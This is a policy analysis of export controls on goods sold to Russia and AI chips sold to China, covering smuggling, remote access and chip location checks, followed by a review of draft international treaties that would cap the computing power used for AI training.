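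India's sales grew as Turkey's fell. In 2023 India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of goods in the high-priority tier that includes navigation equipment, cameras and many electronic parts. Monthly sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July the American deputy Treasury secretary reportedly warned India's banks about payments for such goods, and by September monthly sales were down to $7 million.

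CSIS calls this pattern "whack-a-mole" and finds only a loose match between particular sanctions and changes in trade. Later replacement suppliers sold less, however. Malaysia's sales of high-priority goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand reported a record $32 million in February 2025, less than a quarter of India's peak, but has published no figures since.

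The threat had much less effect on China. Some Chinese banks refused payments, but China remained the main supplier, and the premium it charged Russia did not rise immediately after the order. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia* explains that sanctions on a major Chinese bank would also stop many American companies from paying their Chinese suppliers. Secondary sanctions are therefore most credible against countries whose banks the United States can cut off without serious harm to its own companies.

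### Europe's contract clause and pressure on trading hubs

The EU limits re-export by regulating its own exporters rather than claiming authority over foreign companies. Since March 2024, EU exporters of high-priority and certain other goods have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their sales contracts, with adequate remedies if the buyer breaks it. Sales to coalition partners are exempt, and earlier contracts could run without the clause until December 2024 at the latest.

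The clause avoids the dispute over sovereignty that American re-export licences caused among CoCom members, but it relies on the exporter to discover a breach and act on it. An exporter that has been paid has little reason to investigate, and a reseller further down the chain may never have signed the contract.

The clause's impact is hard to isolate because the clause took effect only about three months after the American order on banks. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that direct exports of the goods most useful to Russia's military had largely stopped, but that the EU's measures against circumvention varied in effectiveness. Member states also enforce the rules differently, so companies can look for a lenient state.

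The evidence for a ban on transit is clearer. From February 2023 the EU barred exporters from sending dual-use goods through Russia to other countries. Losses in transit then fell for these goods compared with unsanctioned ones, but did not stop.

Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of high-priority chips. For two important types, including processors, Hong Kong rather than mainland China replaced the coalition's sales, which suggests that many of the chips are still Western. But Hong Kong's monthly sales barely match the roughly $20 million a month that the Netherlands alone supplied in 2021. The overall growth in Chinese sales is therefore a poor measure of Russia's access to the most advanced chips.

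The effect of pressure on the Emirates is harder to judge because the country publishes no product-level trade data. American officials warned companies there and in Turkey that they could lose access to Western markets. An earlier KSE investigation estimated that the Emirates supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023.

In April 2026, the EU restricted trade with Kyrgyzstan itself by banning exports of certain CNC machines and communications equipment to the country. This was its first use of a power it had created in June 2023. According to RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*, EU exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800 percent above their pre-invasion level. Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200 percent. The percentages are so large partly because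 Kyrgyzstan had traded little of this equipment before.

The trade figures needed to measure the ban's effect are not yet available, and traders may move the business to Kazakhstan, which is in the same customs union. In July 2026 the EU also listed two Kazakh companies, three Kyrgyz companies and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*).

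Intermediary countries also had strong reasons to stay outside the coalition. In 2022 the extra trade from advanced economies equalled 8 to 11 percent of national output in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, though their traders kept only part of this as income. Unlike states that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which lost trade, these countries could gain a profitable new business until the coalition threatened their banks or their own imports.

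### Does a higher price count as success?

The argument that the controls succeed by imposing costs on Russia starts with their effect on Russian companies. Egorov and colleagues found that firms which had imported the banned goods before the war lost 14 percent of their revenue relative to similar firms, and about 20 percent in science and technology. The loss lasted through 2023, and competitors did not make up for it. Firms that had sold to the military were also affected. Mark-ups leave less money for other military purchases, and high-priority imports fell even though the war had increased Russia's need for them.

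Critics can reply that an army will pay almost any price for a part it needs. If, for illustration, chips make up 1 percent of a missile's cost, quadrupling their price adds only 3 percent. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that suppliers outside the coalition had fully replaced lost exports for two-thirds of strategic products. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. The controls have perhaps failed worst on CNC machine tools, which can produce weapons parts for years. Russia paid China a premium of nearly 300 percent for them in 2025, yet they are the only high-priority tier whose imports have grown since the controls began.

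How to judge the controls depends partly on their aim. The EU wanted to weaken Russia's economy and limit its ability to wage war. The revenue losses are good evidence of economic damage, but they do not show how many fewer missiles or drones Russia built. For weapons production, delay matters most before Russia has found new suppliers, and most of the new routes were running within months. The added cost may also matter less over time. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the premium Russia pays across all its suppliers appears to have declined recently, although they say this needs further investigation.

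## AI chips to China since 2022

The restrictions on AI chips for China depend much more on one country's law than the controls on Russia do. The United States decides which chips need a licence, and its foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. Japan and the Netherlands each restrict some chipmaking machines under their own laws. No treaty or informal group commits any of these governments to keep its controls. There is also no agreement for Malaysia and Singapore, where many of the chips go, to join.

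*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes another researcher's description of the American rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Allies still match those rules only partly. In October 2023 the United States tightened its equipment rules, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). By November 2026 senators had proposed a bill to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026).

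### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. A year later it tightened the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced a test based on how fast chips exchange data with one for "performance density", roughly processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into an equally powerful system.

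The 2023 rule also required licences for about 40 other countries, because BIS had seen Chinese companies use third countries to get restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS normally approved sales to most of these countries and refused sales to China. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence wherever it operated.

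In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to its export controls. The next month, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories and packaging companies that make chips to other firms' designs.

In January 2025 the United States also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China stayed under the ban. Small orders needed no licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how buyers that accepted security conditions could get large numbers of chips.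 The tiers thus rewarded outsiders for cooperating, much as CoCom had offered neutral countries easier licensing. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The government also reversed itself on particular goods and companies. It restricted and then permitted sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklists to companies owned by firms already on them, then suspended the extension for a year starting that November (Federal Register, 2025).

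The main rule in force in late 2026 took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, restricts sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and formally repeals the tiers. The government issued it as President Trump left for a meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

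Several bills were still pending. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power over computing that foreigners use through a network. Senate bills would let Congress review chip licences for China and ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Bills not enacted by early January 2027 lapse when the current Congress ends.

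### Licensed sales

There is no shared international rule on chips from which the United States could formally exempt itself, so its licences for sales to China are national policy. In practice, they are the closest equivalent to a reservation, because they let the country with the most control over supply exempt some of its own sales. No other government can veto those sales, whereas any CoCom member could have.

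Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, built the H20 to stay within the limits. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for it. Epoch AI converts this to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022. This measure ignores memory and networking, so it is only a rough guide to a chip's usefulness.

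The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In late 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to the Federal Register (2026). The US government takes 25 percent of the revenue.

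From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked permission to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,000, or 26 percent. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which had asked for about 950,000.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter, when China first allowed them, were less than half as large, so the total is probably below 150,000. Nvidia has since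 stopped all H200 shipments to China.

An exporter's exemption achieved little without a willing importer, as with the shark reservations in CITES. Unlike a reservation, a licence can carry conditions, and the government can refuse the next one, but it cannot easily recover chips already exported.

### Diversion through third countries

Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, which makes the Chinese end of the trade easier for journalists to see than the export end.

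Epoch AI compiled allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the cases include these:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value at maker's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | about $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | $250 million |
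| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | – |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | – |

The two largest cases make up almost 90 percent of the total, and neither is settled. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of selling $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China, though they say that most of the servers went there. The figure for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the difference between the 136,000 processors it reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites, but the missing chips are not necessarily in China. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation in November 2026.

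Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips from the number alleged, which required guessing how much smuggling comes to light. Its median guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI first discounts the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, and reaches a median of about 530,000 by this method. Without that discount, dividing by 25 percent would give over 1.1 million.

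Its other method starts from the Chinese market. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric middle of each range gives a rough idea of the result:

75 sellers × 1,560 chips = 117,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise this figure to about 143,000. The full model for 2024 and 2025 allows for a few very large sellers and gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

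Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The annual amount tripled from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 restriction sent buyers to the black market. The combined range is narrower than either method's range because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

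Other estimates are similar but share much of the same method. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges in its market method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

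Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The number would be lower if Chinese customs recorded black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, or if some of the servers held no AI chips. Even so, Malaysia alone could account for a substantial part of the estimated total.

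### Checking where chips are

A chip that officials could locate after its sale would be harder to divert. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be no more than 400 kilometres away:

distance ≤ 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km

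Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A chip licensed for southern Malaysia should be able to respond quickly to a server in Singapore. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to respond from somewhere else, and a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off.

Inspectors could also visit data centres and compare the chips there with a register. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose such a register, and for factory testing they calculate how likely a random sample is to catch tampered chips. The same formula works for missing ones. If inspectors check a share *p* of all chips and *n* are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

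1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking one chip in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of revealing a loss of 1,000 chips and would almost certainly reveal a loss of 50,000. Inspectors would need access to the buildings that house the chips, which only the host country can guarantee.

Neither method would detect a Chinese company that rents the chips, because they stay where the licence allows.

### Renting chips abroad

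For years BIS advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters but did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in South-East Asia provided this rented computing, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

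ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026 Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. This was about a fifth of China's total computing capacity but a third of the capacity suitable for training the most advanced models, since rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of total capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

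These estimates depend on identifying who uses each data centre, which owners rarely disclose. In a database of large sites, ChinaTalk found that 94 percent of the overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants was in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. This concentration should make enforcement easier, though smaller sites are more likely to be missing from the database.

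The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between them. If an operator will not identify its customers, the exporter must assume that it needs a licence (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

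The rule applies to chips already installed. An operator that later starts serving restricted customers needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and one that already serves them has 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future supplies. BIS also claims that the 2023 wording already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company. That claim fits poorly with its earlier advice, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A company challenging the rule in court could use both points.

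The rule also has several gaps. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos to show. ChinaTalk notes that the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, so the rule's effect on those sites depends heavily on how BIS interprets the exemption. Chinese companies can also still rent from data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent.

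Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so enforcement can begin without new technology. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others.

The value of closing this route can be expressed as a delay. If capacity doubles every *T* months and a rule removes a share *r* of it, regaining the old level takes

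T × log₂(1 / (1 − r)) months

The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese capacity grew as fast, losing the third that is rented would set China back 5.3 months. ChinaTalk's model, which runs to the end of 2028, gives a little over one month of delay for each tenth of rented capacity that the rule stops. Its headline figure of six months is therefore based on the rule stopping only about half of that capacity.

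### Chinese chips and their foreign inputs

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, now sells its Ascend chips as a replacement. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes these chips with older imported machines because the Dutch company ASML is not allowed to sell it the newest ones.

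SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that manufacturing capacity will not hold Huawei back for long. It forecast that SMIC would process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, although 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. But AI processors also need fast memory, which Epoch AI considers the tightest limit on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or about 1 percent if it had only Chinese-made memory.

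Up to three-quarters of Huawei's output in 2026 may therefore depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and on slower substitutes. Stockpiles acquired before a ban, like the ivory in Burundi, can support production afterwards, but only until they run out. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to narrow the gap by 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's processors will become the main limit.

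Chinese companies also design chips that foreign factories make for them. The November 2026 rule ended a procedure that let factories and packaging firms self-certify such chips instead of obtaining a licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and South Korea's Samsung then paused some shipments to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Baidu. Nobody has a good estimate of how many AI chips came through this route.

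### Adding up the routes

No single source measures every route at the same date, so the table combines Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 with ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate that remote access supplied more than a third of China's capacity. The bottom row comes from Epoch AI's comparison of alleged smuggling with China's lawful purchases and domestic production, after subtracting the H20s.

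| Route | H100-equivalents | Rough share |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 0.9 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 24% (12–43%) |
| H20s sold under American rules | 0.22 million | 8% |
| Chinese-made chips and other lawful imports | 1.0 million | 36% |

The total of about 2.8 million is close to ChinaTalk's count of 2.7 million. ChinaTalk reports that a colleague also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work, though he admits to much guesswork. The shares are less certain than the total. ChinaTalk's newer model puts remote access at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total, which implies that China had about 6 million in November 2026. Some of the increase since April is real growth, and some probably comes from the change of model. The H200s sold in 2026 would add only about 2 percent to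 the November total.

Adding members could close the routes in the first two rows, which supplied over half of the capacity. If Malaysia, Singapore and other host countries licensed re-exports and made data centres identify their customers, smugglers and tenants would have to find new locations. These countries' membership would not limit licensed American sales, which only a rule binding the United States could do, and it would not stop Chinese production. The most important members for stopping production would be the countries that make the equipment and memory, above all the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

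The host countries now have a reason to cooperate even without an agreement. The November 2026 rule warns that the United States may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting if a country tolerates evasion. If the threshold calculation used for the Montreal Protocol is applied here, *v* is a country's whole supply of advanced chips plus some of its trade with the United States, and *k* is mainly the income from Chinese tenants. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. However, the threat's reliability depends on one government's policy, and American policy on chips has changed direction several times since 2022.

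### Do the controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites data that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He expects this gap to hold China back because larger models and more experiments need more chips.

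Buyers' behaviour suggests that the shortage is real. They pay large mark-ups for smuggled chips, and in six months companies applied to send China more chips, measured in H100-equivalents, than its estimated stock. Some applications may have been inflated, because companies that expect a partial refusal have reason to ask for more than they need. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If he is right, the controls have not fully kept these chips from Chinese companies, and Chinese chips are not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's for these companies.

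Nvidia argues that the restrictions damage American technology more than they protect it. When the tiers appeared in January 2025, the company said they risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to optimise models for Chinese chips and that alternatives to Nvidia's software are emerging. Developers who switch may not return if the controls are lifted.

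China's import policy weakens Nvidia's case. Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington had released it, and did not allow H200 sales until months after the January 2026 rule. It evidently wants its own chip industry to grow even when foreign chips are available, so American sales may do less to prevent substitution than Nvidia suggests. The policy also weakens the strongest claims for the controls, because it suggests that Chinese leaders are willing to accept a shortage now to gain independence later.

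It is hard to tell how far Chinese chips have already replaced Nvidia's in training, because companies have reason to exaggerate what they achieve with domestic chips and to hide any use of smuggled hardware. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

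Much of the dispute is about timing. The controls on equipment and memory keep outsiders' ability to expand production (*e* in the leakage formula) low for now, while the controls on finished chips raise the price that Chinese producers can charge and so encourage them to invest. Selling China finished chips would weaken that incentive but immediately add to its computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, which favours supporters of the chip controls for this decade, provided the equipment and memory controls hold. ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American models to be narrower than the gap in computing power, because developers who follow can copy methods and train on the outputs of leading models.

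## Draft treaties restricting AI chips and training

A new administration or a summit in Beijing can change the American chip controls. A treaty would be harder to reverse, but in late 2026 no binding international agreement restricted trade in AI chips or the training of AI models. There were only researchers' draft texts and some official talks. Governments had agreed at a series of AI summits to work towards common thresholds for dangerous systems, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) described efforts to reach an agreement as "still in very early stages".

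*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed text. MIRI is an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so.

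The MIRI draft mainly limits the computation used to train a model, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Parties must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at a declared, monitored site. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body.

### Chip sales under the MIRI draft

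Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consensus of the Executive Council, even between parties. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can go on producing them. They worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

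Parties may not sell non-parties any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology unless the technical body authorises the sale. This restriction extends far beyond AI and includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. It is unclear whether it covers chips inside finished products. If it does, *v* in the threshold calculation used for the Montreal Protocol would include much of a country's supply of modern electronics, and few governments could accept losing that supply by staying out. But members would lose those sales, so they would have good reason to press the technical body for exceptions.

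Non-parties could still rent chips located in member countries. Scher and colleagues allow this because monitors would check how those chips are used, whoever the customer is. They add that parties could later bar non-parties from renting chips or from using AI models over a network.

Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. This would provide for inspections but not trade. If Taiwan counted as a non-party, Article VI of the draft would create a presumption against selling its factories the equipment they need. A workable treaty would have to treat Taiwan as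 a party for trade.

### Exceptions, amendments and exit

Under Article IV, the technical body may allow training for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director considers safe. Some of these training runs may exceed the cap if the body supervises them. These permissions are exceptions rather than reservations, and any Council member can veto them. Only Council members have this veto, whereas every member of CoCom had one.

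Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree on them. Other parties may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote on amendments. The director can also change the training cap immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. A party that dislikes a change can lawfully avoid it only by leaving the treaty, whereas under CITES it could opt out, and under the Montreal Protocol it could decline to ratify an amendment.

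Article XV requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They also suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

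These terms discourage a state from joining only to obtain chips. But they also make joining riskier, because a government that later regretted it would lose its AI industry. If Helfer is right that flexible clauses work like insurance, the states with the most chips would demand the most reassurance before signing.

### Three other designs

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international AI agency had found that the country was following the agency's safety rules. A country that later complied could regain access. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries whose weak rules would attract AI developers, much as low taxes attract companies to tax havens.

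Only a few countries would need to join at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making the chips. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, at least initially. The agreement would also cover far fewer goods than the MIRI draft, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips. Complying would therefore cost exporters less, but countries would also lose less by staying out.

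*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing, possessing, transferring or using AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two states with no AI industry could bring it into effect. It does not restrict chip sales to non-members, and it provides for the benefits of safe AI to be distributed globally, not only among members. The first members would therefore give up advanced AI without putting any trade pressure on others to join.

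Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a cap and asks how it should end. The proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend it by two years or end it.

| Design | Starts | Chips for non-members | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No clause | Presumption of denial | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
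| Miotti | After two ratifications | No clause | 6 months' notice |
| Belfield | In stages | None in large quantities without approved safeguards | – |
| Finke | Assumes NATO and China have signed | – | 4 months' notice |

The notice periods differ because Finke and Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about different states. Finke worries about an outsider getting enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so Finke wants members to be free to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues worry more about the departing member and want a year to secure its chips. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI. The risk of chips reaching non-members therefore affects how firmly members will commit to the treaty.

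### What silence about reservations would mean

Neither the MIRI draft nor Miotti's treaty has a clause on reservations, and Belfield describes an agreement in prose without drafting its articles. Finke uses the term reservation provisions for any provision that allows a treaty to change after it takes effect, which is much broader than the Vienna Convention's meaning.

Under the general rule, a treaty that does not mention reservations allows any that are compatible with its object and purpose. An exemption from the training cap would clearly fail this test, but a state would have a better argument for excluding inspections at a few military sites. Each of the other parties to Miotti's treaty would judge for itself whether a reservation was compatible. Because the ban expressly covers "civilian or military" development, an exemption for the armed forces would be hard to defend.

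A different rule would probably apply to the MIRI draft because it creates an organisation. Under the Vienna Convention, a reservation to an organisation's founding treaty needs the consent of the organisation's competent organ unless the treaty provides otherwise. That organ would most likely be the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block any other state's reservation, including each other's. Negotiators could avoid a dispute over this by banning reservations, as the Montreal Protocol does, or by listing the ones they permit.

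The MIRI draft also has no provision on how it enters into force, although several of its deadlines run from the date it takes effect. By default, a treaty takes effect only when all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound. One reluctant negotiating state could therefore delay the agreement, whereas Miotti's treaty could take effect with very few members.

### Why a tiny leak can break a training cap

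Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Reaching the cap therefore takes about 11,700 chip-days of work, and *n* chips need

11,700 / n days

The table uses this formula and scales up the authors' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. The last column gives their judgement of how easily authorities could find a data centre of each size.

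| H100s | Time to reach the cap | Cost of chips | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | $0.5 million | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | $3 million | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | $31 million | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | $310 million | Probably fairly easy |

One thousand H100s are about 0.005 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

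The harm from leakage in the ivory trade is roughly proportional to volume, so if a ban stops 99 percent of the killing, the remaining 1 percent does about 1 percent of the original damage. Under a training cap, harm is not proportional to leakage, because a leak of 0.005 percent of the world's chips is enough to break the cap. The leakage rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a cap is working. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they insist on tracking down old chips as well as new ones, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the total.

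The time it takes to find a hidden site matters as much as the number of chips there. A site with 130 H100s can reach the cap if inspectors need 90 days to find it, but it would need 390 if they find it in 30.

Old chips also remain a problem for longer than Belfield suggests. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them obsolete. That is a good argument about companies competing to build the best model, but 1,000 working H100s can reach a fixed cap in 12 days however old they are.

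A would-be violator could also spread the chips over many buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s would contain 1,008 chips, each group just small enough to avoid registration. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as one group, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to notice the connection. Slow links between the buildings would also lengthen the training.

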